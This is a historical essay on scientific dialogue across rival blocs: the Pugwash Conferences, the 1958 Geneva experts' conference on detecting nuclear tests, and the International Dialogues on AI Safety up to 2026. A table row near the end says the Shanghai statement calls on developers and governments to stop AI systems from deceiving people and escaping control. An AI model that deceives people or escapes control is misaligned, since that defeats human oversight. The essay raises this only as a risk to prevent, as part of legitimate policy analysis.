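On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement to an audience in London. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died that April. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. The signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race, and they asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss what to do about it. This Russell–Einstein Manifesto led two years later to a meeting of 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

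The meetings continued as the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which organizers of AI dialogues now look to as a model. In 1995 the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, its first secretary general. A small Continuing Committee, whose members were at first all American, British or Soviet, decided whom to invite. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days. They were not allowed to say outside the meeting who had made a remark. The hosts set aside small rooms for private talks and organized dinners, concerts and walks for the free hours.

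### Loyalties at the table

The founders claimed that scientists' training gives them a common language, and that scientists, as scientists, can suspend their national and political loyalties for the length of a discussion. In 1962 Rotblat described the participants as "representing nobody but ourselves". The second claim goes further than Merton's norm of universalism, which does not require scientists to put aside their own loyalties.

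In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the introduction to a volume of studies based on archives in several countries, Kraft and Sachse (2020) conclude that the second claim was false. Participants could not give up their allegiances, and postured along national and bloc lines throughout, most of all in a crisis. Rotblat remembered the conference at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961 as especially bitter. It met less than a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and just after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests.

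But Kraft and Sachse also think that Pugwash could not have done without the claim, which they call a myth and say the leaders mostly knew was one. It gave scientists a reason to come and a loyalty to something other than their state, which helped to preserve goodwill when relations were at their worst. It also fit what politicians already believed about scientists, which made the conferences easier to take seriously. This is an interpretation of letters and speeches, and there is no way to test whether the scientists would have stopped coming without the myth. It is still plausible, and it means that a dialogue can benefit from its members' belief in their own neutrality even when they are not neutral.

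The participants also differed in their ties to their governments. Communist governments chose their scientists for political reliability, briefed them before a conference and questioned them afterwards. The Soviet committee members Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat in Britain and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were free to criticize their governments, but those governments distrusted them and seldom listened. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": scientists in a centralized dictatorship can reach the people in power more easily than scientists in a democracy. Kraft and Sachse regard the imbalance as a weakness but also as an asset, because it gave Western governments insight into the Kremlin. From about 1960 the American and British governments began to send their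 own people, including Henry Kissinger and the British scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman.

Rotblat returned to the problem of briefed participants when Pugwash (1981) devoted much of an issue of its newsletter to the organization's future. He accepted that some people arrived with instructions and that some countries sent mainly people with official views, but he thought it mattered that nobody admitted this openly. A participant who claims to speak as an individual cannot reject an argument by saying that it conflicts with his brief, so he has to answer it. According to Rotblat, both sides sometimes ended up compromising.

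Rotblat compared Pugwash with the Soviet–American Disarmament Study group, an offshoot whose members stood closer to their governments. In his account, the group broke off abruptly when the Vietnam War became serious, because the authorities would not allow any talks that looked official, while Pugwash went on discussing the war itself. He was writing years later in defence of Pugwash's informality, and the break may have been shorter than he implies, since historians also connect the group with the missile-defence treaty of 1972. Kubbig (1998) supports his broader point, calling the Pugwash scientists icebreakers who kept communication open during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, though the archives also revealed the limits of what they could do.

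Being informal did not protect Pugwash from suspicion at home. American foundations were reluctant to fund anything that might look sympathetic to communism, so Eaton's money was welcome at first. But Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and publicly called for cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the American participants came to see their connection to him as a liability. They refused further support from him and said he had never had a say in what the conferences discussed. The association was damaging even without evidence that he had influenced the agenda. An AI dialogue would probably face the same problem if it took money from a company or ministry with an obvious stake in the outcome.

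### The German question

Pugwash presented itself as a source of technical expertise on disarmament, but one of its longest disputes was about whether East Germany existed as a state. West Germany refused to recognize East Germany and worked to isolate it under the Hallstein Doctrine. NATO countries did not accept East German passports. To visit one, an East German scientist needed a substitute document, issued by an Allied office in Berlin, that gave the holder's nationality as "presumed German".

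According to *Confronting the German Problem* (Kraft, 2020), Pugwash invited East Germans on equal terms, but they attended only two of the first ten meetings. The physicist Max Steenbeck wrote a paper on the social responsibility of scholars for the tenth, in London in 1962, but could not deliver it because the Allied office refused him travel documents. The committee's minutes from these years rarely mention East Germany. Pugwash claimed to stand above the blocs, yet it let the Western position on recognizing East Germany decide who could attend, apparently without much discussion.

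European members solved the practical problem quietly. Werner Kliefoth, a West German physicist, wrote to Rotblat that German scientists could not approach each other directly without doing harm. He proposed that they try to clear things up at a small meeting on neutral ground, though "of course not as an official agenda item". Sixteen scientists from twelve countries met in Geneva in March 1963. They recommended holding future conferences, where practicable, in countries that did not cause "visa difficulties", and did not mention East Germany or NATO. The committee agreed, seemingly with little debate, and held the next three conferences in Yugoslavia, India and Czechoslovakia.

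The Geneva recommendation treated a dispute about statehood as a matter of travel arrangements. Everyone involved knew what "visa difficulties" meant, so the wording probably misled nobody in Pugwash, and it allowed the East Germans to attend without asking anyone to take a position on recognition. But it did not settle the dispute. The committee still wanted to alternate conferences between East and West, and the East Germans had trouble again when a conference was held in Venice in 1965.

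In Geneva, Steenbeck and the West German physicist Gerd Burkhardt also agreed to co-write a paper on the German problem for the September 1963 conference in Dubrovnik. They wrote some passages jointly and others separately, under four headings: the partition of Germany, reunification, the political conditions for a disarmament zone, and Berlin. Rotblat asked them to mark their differences clearly so that nobody would read only one side.

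Burkhardt and Steenbeck agreed on more than their governments did. Both accepted that Germany had caused the war and had to answer for the consequences. Both called early reunification an illusion and thought that arms agreements would not bring peace to Central Europe unless governments also removed the political causes of tension. Burkhardt criticized the West German government for encouraging hopes of regaining land lost to Poland. In the separate passages, Steenbeck demanded an end to the Hallstein Doctrine and attacked West German rearmament, while Burkhardt asked East Germany to relax its travel restrictions. On Berlin, each man essentially repeated his government's position.

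The paper is a good example of an openly recorded disagreement, but it owes little to science, and nothing in it depended on physics. Burkhardt and Steenbeck came from opposing sides of the conflict, like the people Kelman later invited to workshops, and their being German mattered as much to the project as their being physicists. They were not acting independently, either. The East German Pugwash group planned to discuss Steenbeck's text before the conference, and a colleague with closer ties to the ruling party went to Dubrovnik in his place, for reasons that remain unclear.

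At the same conference, a working group on nuclear-free zones criticized the Western alliance in a joint report, particularly West Germany for its reluctance to discuss such a zone in Central Europe. A year later, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, another group urged West Germany and the former occupying powers to recognize Germany's existing frontiers. These reports drew sharp criticism in the West, especially in the United States, and contributed to what senior Pugwash members regarded by 1967 as a crisis.

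In the 1981 newsletter, the physicist Francesco Calogero described a mechanism that may explain why the reports favored one side. Some political systems let an eminent person criticize the government and keep some influence over it, and others do not. A group that works by consensus can therefore publish criticism of the first kind of government much more easily than of the second, so the group will look biased because of what it omits. A Chinese–American statement on AI could have the same problem even if every sentence in it were true. Burkhardt and Steenbeck avoided this problem by signing their opinions separately.

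Officials in both German states discussed the joint paper, but Kraft leaves open whether it changed anything. The two states agreed to normal relations in 1972, after a new government in Bonn had changed West German policy. The scientists may have made the new policy a little easier to imagine, but politicians settled the question of recognition.

### The battle over wording

By 1981, Pugwash had been writing joint reports for more than two decades, and its director-general, Martin Kaplan, complained in the newsletter of the "frequently futile battle of words" over working-group reports at the annual conferences. The organizers of several smaller meetings had already stopped trying for a full agreed statement. Instead, the executive committee issued any public statement, and one or two participants wrote a personal account.

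The physicists Rudolf Peierls and Carlo Schaerf proposed something similar for the conferences. They observed that a typical report mixed three things:

- a few agreed and constructive statements, if there were any;
- problems on which the group did not agree but came to understand its disagreement better;
- topics that the group discussed without reaching either agreement or clarity.

They wanted the whole group to approve only the agreed statements. A rapporteur would describe the rest of the discussion and sign that account, so that it committed nobody else. Where the discussion had clarified a disagreement, people from each side would help write that part. This was close to what Burkhardt and Steenbeck had done in 1963. It would have kept a record of the disagreements that a consensus text tends to leave out.

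Two delegations could also sincerely sign the same phrase but make incompatible promises, a problem that better drafting would not fix. The physicist Klaus Gottstein warned that "non-use of force" had very different meanings in the East and the West. As he understood Soviet doctrine, it ruled out force against governments and movements friendly to the Soviet Union, but always allowed support for friendly movements that used force against hostile governments. Gottstein recommended learning the other side's vocabulary, which requires discussing political doctrine.

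Chemical weapons were a more promising subject for technical work, since Pugwash had a specialist group on them and several of its members advised their countries' delegations at the official disarmament talks in Geneva. Julian Perry Robinson, from Britain, and Karlheinz Lohs, from East Germany, described the group's April 1981 workshop. They wrote that after a decade of official talks, only a few strictly technical matters still needed clarification, such as a standard way to measure toxicity and a list of chemicals that could be used to make weapons. Negotiators would need this work to finish a treaty, but the lack of it was not holding them up.

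The workshop kept returning to a harder problem: how a country that declares only a small stock of old weapons could convince rivals who wrongly believe it has a large modern arsenal. Chemists can test what inspectors find, but they cannot say how much searching will satisfy a suspicious government. Robinson and Lohs concluded that such questions had a technical element but were essentially political. The participants disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted to avoid politics altogether, while others suggested regional agreements and a halt to producing the most toxic agents.

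Several contributors to the newsletter objected to the agenda. Etienne Bauer, from France, complained that Pugwash studied weapons but not why states acquire them. Samuel Okoye of the University of Nigeria argued that fear of nuclear war meant most to people with comfortable lives to lose, and quoted an Igbo proverb: "he who is already on the ground need fear no fall". Okoye said that if Pugwash wanted to serve all of mankind, it should pay more attention to justice between rich and poor countries and to the use of science for human welfare.

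Most participants at the symposium where Okoye spoke preferred to keep nuclear war as the main concern and to discuss development mainly where it affected possible conflicts. They argued, among other reasons, that many other organizations already worked on development, and they printed Okoye's paper in full. By the standard of openness, they set the dispute aside rather than hiding it. But Okoye was one of very few participants from a poor country, and the majority who gave development lower priority came mostly from countries that were already developed.

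### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The best case for Pugwash concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many American experts had concluded that ABMs would make both sides less safe, even though they look purely defensive. If one country can stop some of its rival's missiles, the rival will build more to make sure enough get through. In a crisis, the defended country may also be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the few missiles that survive. In January 1964, two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defence to the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India.

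In June 1967, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. Five years later, the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted each of them to two missile-defence sites. Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash participants had significantly influenced the Soviet change of policy. In his account, Soviet scientists accepted the case for limits in discussions with Americans and then took it to their own government.

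This would be the kind of effect Haas's theory predicts, in which experts change what a government believes its interests are. It would also come close to meeting a demanding test for a resolved disagreement, because the Soviet side gave up a position it had defended and the treaty stayed in force for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. But Evangelista's claim holds only if the Soviet scientists changed their minds because of these meetings and would not have done so otherwise, if they passed the argument on, and if it affected the decision.

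Rani examined these steps in a case study for the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which relies largely on Evangelista's evidence. Rani thinks that Pugwash probably made a significant contribution, but finds only weak evidence that the scientists changed their government's view. Soviet leaders already had other strong reasons to favour limits. Rani thinks it about as likely that they would have agreed anyway as that the scientists' concerns were important in persuading them.

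One reader of the study, a doctoral student working on the history of arms control, noted that the 1972 agreements also needed the official negotiations and a private channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The same reader worried that choosing Pugwash because it is famous for succeeding meant selecting the case by its outcome. Rani answered that the aim was to find out how much such a dialogue can achieve at its best. That is reasonable, but an organizer cannot then use the case to predict what an ordinary dialogue will achieve. Another reader asked how even odds that the scientists mattered could support Rani's conclusion that unofficial talks can have "very large effects". The treaty is weaker evidence for that conclusion than its reputation suggests.

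More archival work may not settle how much influence Pugwash had. Its members preferred to conduct sensitive business in person or by telephone, and many government records on nuclear policy remain secret. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) also lists the private meetings and the organization's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Many other people were trying to influence the superpowers too, on what *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), following Evangelista, calls a "crowded stage". Kraft and Sachse would rather ask what Pugwash meant to its members than keep trying to measure its influence, and they suggest that its long life is a sign of its usefulness. But an organization can also last because it asks little of the governments that tolerate it. William Epstein, a disarmament adviser, wrote in the 1981 newsletter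 that Pugwash had failed, along with the United Nations and the governments themselves, because the arms race went on. He attributed the failure to a lack of political will rather than a lack of ideas or plans.

If Evangelista is right about the treaty, the scientists' ties to their own countries were probably part of the reason. Engineers could estimate how well a defence would work and what it would cost to overwhelm it. But the argument also depended on how the United States would respond to Soviet defences, and on that question an American with contacts in Washington was a better source than a scientist with no national ties. The Soviet participants' official ties made them poor examples of scientific independence, but also gave them access to their leaders, so the argument had a chance of reaching the Kremlin.

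## The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests

In July 1958, a year after the first Pugwash conference, eight governments sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear weapons tests. The Conference of Experts ended on 21 August with an agreed report. Governments chose the delegates and received their conclusions, so the conference provides little evidence about the value of unofficial status. But it is a good test of technical framing, because the governments had agreed to discuss almost nothing except the technical question.

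### Why governments sent scientists

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and many people feared the radioactive fallout from their tests. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to begin a series of its own. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, the American administration needed a reply but was divided about what it wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, would accept a test ban only if weapons production also stopped, while others would have accepted a ban alone. Both camps could support a meeting of experts on monitoring, which the United States had been proposing since 1957, because it seemed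 to commit them to nothing.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles repeated the proposal in a letter that President Eisenhower sent on 8 April. Dulles thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was very unlikely to accept. In a second letter, which the State Department sent without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, Eisenhower called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Khrushchev, who had argued that experts could contribute nothing until governments agreed, accepted the meeting on 9 May. Nobody in Washington had worked out what the United States would do if the experts succeeded.

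The Western panel came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern one from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told colleagues that the allied members would serve as individual experts, not government representatives, although the United States would choose them. But the British members all held government posts. American officials tried to balance scientists who favoured a ban against scientists who doubted it, which would have been unnecessary if the task had been purely factual. They left out Edward Teller, the physicist who opposed a ban most strongly. The Western panel's chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a reputation for neutrality, but he belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had concluded in April that a lasting halt to tests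 would favour the United States, according to a declassified record posted by the human-rights group ICAAD.

The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet scientists. Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat in their delegation, never spoke in the formal sessions but clearly had great influence on the Eastern position. The Americans brought three fairly junior State Department officials as advisers. Dulles told reporters that the American experts had a "purely scientific technical job" and that he did not expect them to need political guidance.

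### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

The delegations had little trouble with most tests in the air or the sea, which produce detectable sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test may release no debris at all, leaving distant observers with only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The best clue for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every seismograph around it should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a break, and the ground usually moves outward in some directions and inward in others. If a station clearly records a first movement inward, the event was an earthquake. With a weak event, however, the earth's background noise can hide the first movement, and an observer may mistake the second swing,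 which goes the opposite way, for the first. The delegations agreed that at least five stations should receive a clear signal.

The method works by ruling out earthquakes. The experts estimated that their network would identify as natural about 90 percent of continental earthquakes with signals as strong as those of a five-kiloton explosion (5,000 tons of TNT). That would leave 20 to 100 such events a year worldwide that nobody could identify from seismic records. An inspection team could visit the site of a suspicious one. The 90 percent is the share of earthquakes the network could rule out, not the chance of catching a secret test, which would be among the events left unidentified.

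These estimates depended heavily on one American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which was the only deep underground test the United States had carried out. Rainier also gave the only evidence of what an inspection might involve. Investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off still took more than two months to find radioactive material.

No affordable network could identify every explosion, so somebody had to choose the yield above which the system should work reliably. Seismologists can say how many monitoring posts a given threshold requires, but not how small a secret test a country can safely ignore, because that depends on what a rival could learn from small tests and how far the country trusts that rival. Jacobson and Stein call this a political judgment that needed a decision at the highest level. The administration did not make that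 decision before the conference, although several scientists had asked for one. Anyone who sets a threshold of computing power for AI rules faces a similar choice.

The scientists therefore bargained over it themselves. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Western scientists calculated that such a network would detect and identify 5 percent of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50 percent of five-kiloton ones and 90 percent of twenty-kiloton ones. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that a 90 percent success rate at one kiloton would take about 650 posts. The British physicist William Penney then presented a network of about 170 land posts and several ships. It would work well for underground explosions only if they were about five kilotons or more, and the Soviet side accepted it within a week.

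Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA later released, that the conference finally recommended 160 to 170 land posts and about 10 ships. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and the posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and 1,700 in quieter continental ones. Jacobson and Stein give the same total, 170 to 180 posts on land and sea. Scoville expected the Soviet Union to have 15 to 20 of them. The number depended on seismology, but also on how many foreign-supervised posts the Soviet Union would tolerate and how small a test the West insisted on detecting.

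### Political decisions in technical form

Some of the discussion followed Merton's norms. The Soviet scientists used theory to estimate how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges. After some argument, the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figures, which made monitoring look harder than their government wanted.

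Collecting radioactive debris by aircraft was a more sensitive subject. The Western scientists wanted it because aircraft gave faster and better samples. The Soviet scientists insisted that ground stations were enough, though Scoville thought their real worry was spying. After delaying for several weeks, apparently to wait for instructions, the Soviet scientists agreed to occasional flights over national territory. The country being overflown would supply the aircraft and set the route in advance, and foreign observers could be on board. This was the only subject on which Fisk's delegation referred the exact wording to Washington.

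Scoville counted these flights as one of three major political concessions that the Soviet Union made in the technical talks, along with the number of posts and the principle of on-site inspection. He concluded that Soviet leaders did not intend to cheat. Scoville was a participant and his reading is optimistic, but the concessions were real, and a technical discussion had made them easier to offer. They were also incomplete, since nobody had settled who would order an inspection or whether the host country could refuse it.

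The scientists set some political questions aside openly. When Fedorov raised the nationality of the staff at the control posts and the order in which countries should build them, the Western side refused to discuss either because both were political. The treatment of China was less open. Dulles wanted posts there, partly because the Soviet Union might otherwise test on its ally's territory, but the United States did not recognize the Chinese government. The American scientists therefore had instructions not to mention China and to insist on a "worldwide" system. This geographic term hid a dispute about which government represented China.

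Fisk suggested that the report list all three networks with their strengths and weaknesses, which would have left governments to choose the level of risk, but Fedorov would accept only a single recommendation. For several days Fisk asked Washington whether Penney's network carried an acceptable risk, and got no answer. The two sides agreed on that network anyway on 11 August. The State Department's *Proposed Policy on Nuclear Tests*, written near the end of the talks, still called for early decisions on whether to continue testing.

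The communiqué said it was "technically feasible" to set up "a workable and effective control system", with certain capabilities and limitations. Most people probably took this to mean a test ban was now possible. On 22 August Eisenhower welcomed the conclusion, especially because Soviet experts shared it, and offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the report. For the next three years the diplomats treated the number of control posts, 170 to 180, as fixed.

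### The new data

The treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The United States had finished a series of underground tests the day before. Seismologists compared two of these, of 5 and 19 kilotons, with Rainier and found that they had overestimated Rainier's signal. The original estimate used seven stations with unusually strong readings and left out three at similar distances that had recorded nothing. They lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

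This correction matters more than it sounds, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale and weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. If an explosion of a given size produces a weaker signal, it resembles many more earthquakes. The first movement was also harder to read than expected, because it had to be three times as strong as the background noise instead of twice. A panel under Lloyd Berkner, a scientific administrator, estimated that the Geneva network would leave 1,500 events a year unidentified at five kilotons and above, compared with the conference's estimate of 20 to 100. Better instruments could reduce this to 300.

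The Americans gave the Soviet delegation the new data on 5 January 1959. Three weeks earlier, the Western delegations had proposed inspecting every unidentified event of five kilotons or more, so the correction implied many more foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Tsarapkin, who now led the Soviet negotiators, accused the West of inventing a pretext and refused to reopen the experts' conclusions. Two Soviet scientists correctly objected in *Pravda* that the correction was within the margin of error, which was 0.4 in either direction, about twice the size of the correction. American scientists had at first dismissed the change for the same reason. But such a wide margin also meant that the original estimate of 20 to 100 had never been a firm basis for a treaty.

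Supporters of a ban then suffered a worse setback. Teller asked colleagues to look for ways of evading the network, and the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of about 300. Hiding a ten-kiloton test this way would require a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet down. Hans Bethe, who had argued in Geneva that muffling would not work, accepted the theory, though many scientists doubted that anyone could dig the hole. Jacobson and Stein observe that the United States moved faster to test whether explosions could be muffled than to test whether the network could be improved. This fits Sarewitz's account of how uncertainty grows when the stakes are high, since opponents of a ban had a motive to find reasons monitoring would fail.

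In November 1959 the governments sent scientists to Geneva again to examine the data. This time the Soviet scientists evidently could not accept any text that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The American scientists did not have comparable instructions, but they knew that negotiators would hold them to every word, so they made their estimates as cautious as they could. Bethe told the meeting that knowledge of instruments had improved since 1958 and that the experts of a future control commission would know no better. The experience made officials in Washington doubt that scientists could stay out of politics in such a political setting. By 1962 the United States preferred to settle the technical facts at home and then send its scientists to explain them.

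### How many inspections a year?

In early 1959 Fedorov privately told the British delegate David Ormsby-Gore that the Soviet Union would find inspections easier to accept if it knew how many to expect, and suggested an annual quota. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, put the idea to Khrushchev in Moscow, and Khrushchev adopted it in April. He wanted a small number, and argued that the mere possibility of an inspection would deter cheating. In Washington the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, who opposed the quota, insisted that it was a technical question on which experts should prevail, but the State Department replied that it was political.

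If a country hides one test among its unidentified events, inspectors choose sites at random, and a team always finds the evidence when it goes to the right place, the chance of catching the test is the number of inspections divided by the number of unidentified events. In January 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney estimated that 100 to 600 of the world's 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year, or between a seventh and a fifth, would occur in the Soviet Union and China. The table applies that share to the worldwide figures from the 1958 conference and the Berkner panel.

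| Estimate | Unidentified events a year, worldwide | In the Soviet Union and China | Chance with 3 inspections | Chance with 10 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 conference, 5 kilotons and above | 20–100 | 3–20 | 15–100% | 50–100% |
| New data, 5 kilotons and above | 1,500 | 210–300 | about 1% | 3–5% |
| New data and better instruments, 5 kilotons and above | 300 | 43–60 | 5–7% | 17–23% |
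| New data, 20 kilotons and above | 60 | 9–12 | 25–33% | 83–100% |
| New data and better instruments, 20 kilotons and above | 15 | 2–3 | 100% | 100% |

Going from three inspections to ten multiplies the chance of catching a secret test by a little over three at most. Raising the threshold from five kilotons to twenty, with the same instruments, cuts the number of suspicious events by a factor of 25. The governments argued for years about the inspection quota, but the threshold mattered much more, and nobody in Washington had wanted to set one in 1958.

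These assumptions are crude and could make the estimated chance of detection too low or too high. Inspectors would not really choose at random, since a tremor in a region without earthquakes would stand out. If other evidence reduced the suspects to 20, three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding the test and ten would have a 50 percent chance. A country developing a new weapon might also need several tests. With five tests hidden among 100 events, the chance of inspecting at least one is about 14 percent with three inspections and 42 percent with ten. But a team could go to the right place and find nothing, as the slow search after Rainier suggests. These calculations also don't show how high the chance must be to deter a government. That depends on how much the government would lose from exposure and how reckless it is, so 10 percent might be enough in one case and 50 percent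 too low in another.

By late 1962 the two sides were fairly close. The lowest American demand had been 12 inspections a year, and in November the American negotiator Arthur Dean mentioned 8 to 10. The Soviet Union had withdrawn an offer of three in November 1961, but in December 1962 it offered two or three. Khrushchev believed this would be enough, partly because of a conversation between Fedorov and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who knew each other through Pugwash. Wiesner had meant only to restart the negotiations. When the United States held to its figure, Khrushchev felt betrayed, and he later said he could not have asked his colleagues for another concession.

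The figures proposed for the quota only partly followed the seismology, which suggests that the quota was not really a seismological question. In 1962 researchers found that the Soviet Union had only about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above the size of a two-kiloton test, not the roughly 600 they had extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936. The United States cited this research when it reduced its demand, but the reduction was much smaller than the fall in the estimate. No discovery about earthquakes explains why the Soviet offer went from three to none and back to three.

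The conditions attached to the offers show that the dispute over the number of inspections was mostly a proxy for a disagreement about how much access to its territory the Soviet Union should give in exchange for a treaty, though the number also had some bearing on detection. Khrushchev wanted inspectors to travel without cameras, in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows. Kennedy promised that the United States would not use inspections to gather other intelligence, but American officials did have other reasons for wanting them. The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed continued pressure on the Soviet Union to open its territory as an important argument for one of its treaty proposals, and Jacobson and Stein report that the CIA had wanted to penetrate Soviet secrecy. In early 1963 the West asked to settle how inspections would work before fixing the number, while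 the Soviet Union wanted to fix the number first.

Further seismological research did not end the disagreement. In August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where a ban required no inspections on any country's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests.

### Gilpin's criticism and a later group of experts

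The political scientist Robert Gilpin, in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, criticized Washington for handing political choices to scientists as if they were technical ones. Henry Kissinger had made a similar complaint in October 1958, writing that the conference had forced a critical policy decision on the United States when "only its technical aspects had been fully explored". Gilpin also thought that the American scientists were as political as the Soviet ones but didn't realize it. Jacobson and Stein accept that this may be true of each group's effect, but see important differences in method and style.

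The main reply to Gilpin is that the conference got the test-ban talks started. Western governments had treated a test ban as part of a larger disarmament package on which nobody could agree, but within ten weeks of the conference they were negotiating about tests. In January 1959 the United States and Britain stopped making the ban depend on progress in other fields, and the talks continued in various forums until the treaty of 1963. This was an achievement, and a purely political conference might never have met. But it does not address Gilpin's criticism. Governments could have sent the same scientists and told them what threshold to assume, or accepted Fisk's report with three options. Either would have started the talks without leaving the scientists to decide how much risk their countries should take.

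A later body came closer to that division of labour. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Governments nominated its members too, but its mandate was to describe how such a network should work, not to judge whether the network would be good enough to police a treaty. That left diplomats to decide how much risk was acceptable, the question that had caused so much trouble in 1958.

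The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their talks on a complete test ban in 1980, and serious multilateral negotiations did not begin until 1994. But the scientists kept meeting. They ran large trials of data exchange in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, so governments had a working prototype when they finally wanted a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a network of 170 seismic stations, along with instruments that detect sound waves and sample the air for radioactive material.

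The treaty's drafters handled inspections politically. They required at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve each inspection, and set no annual quota. The treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so no country can yet demand an inspection. The stations have been running for years, and they detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

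## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and Western countries, write and sign joint statements on the risks of AI. Four computer scientists founded the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

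FAR.AI, an American non-profit, organized the first meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the 2023 guide to such dialogues with Guest and Aird, then founded the Safe AI Forum with Conor McGurk to run the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI and was independent by May 2025, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, so it should avoid the kind of trouble Pugwash had with Cyrus Eaton. The Packard Foundation, an American charity, is one of its funders and lists $450,000 in grants for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

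| Meeting | Date | Partners | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Governments should register and audit the most capable models |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | No AI system should cross five red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | States should prepare for emergencies, require proof of safety and fund ways to check each other's claims |
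| Shanghai | July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Developers and governments should stop AI systems from deceiving people and escaping control |
| London | April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | States should work to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

### From discussion to statement

Participants write their statements quickly and usually meet officials right afterwards. In Beijing they discussed research and possible regulation on the first day, agreed on a text by the end of it, and presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that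 participants in Venice spent the first half of the meeting on the statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

In Shanghai they again took the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. That week the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed several of the statements (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC*, 2025). Chen is also one of the 24 members of the Politburo, part of the Communist Party's top leadership. The organizers describe no comparable session with serving American officials. This contrast fits the "paradox of state strength" that Evangelista saw in the Cold War.

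The schedule probably encourages the narrowing that Emery wanted to prevent. The Beijing participants had about a day to write a statement everyone could sign, and they knew Chinese officials would hear it the next morning. A paragraph on chip exports would have been hard to write in that time and awkward to present to the officials.

### What the signatories agreed on

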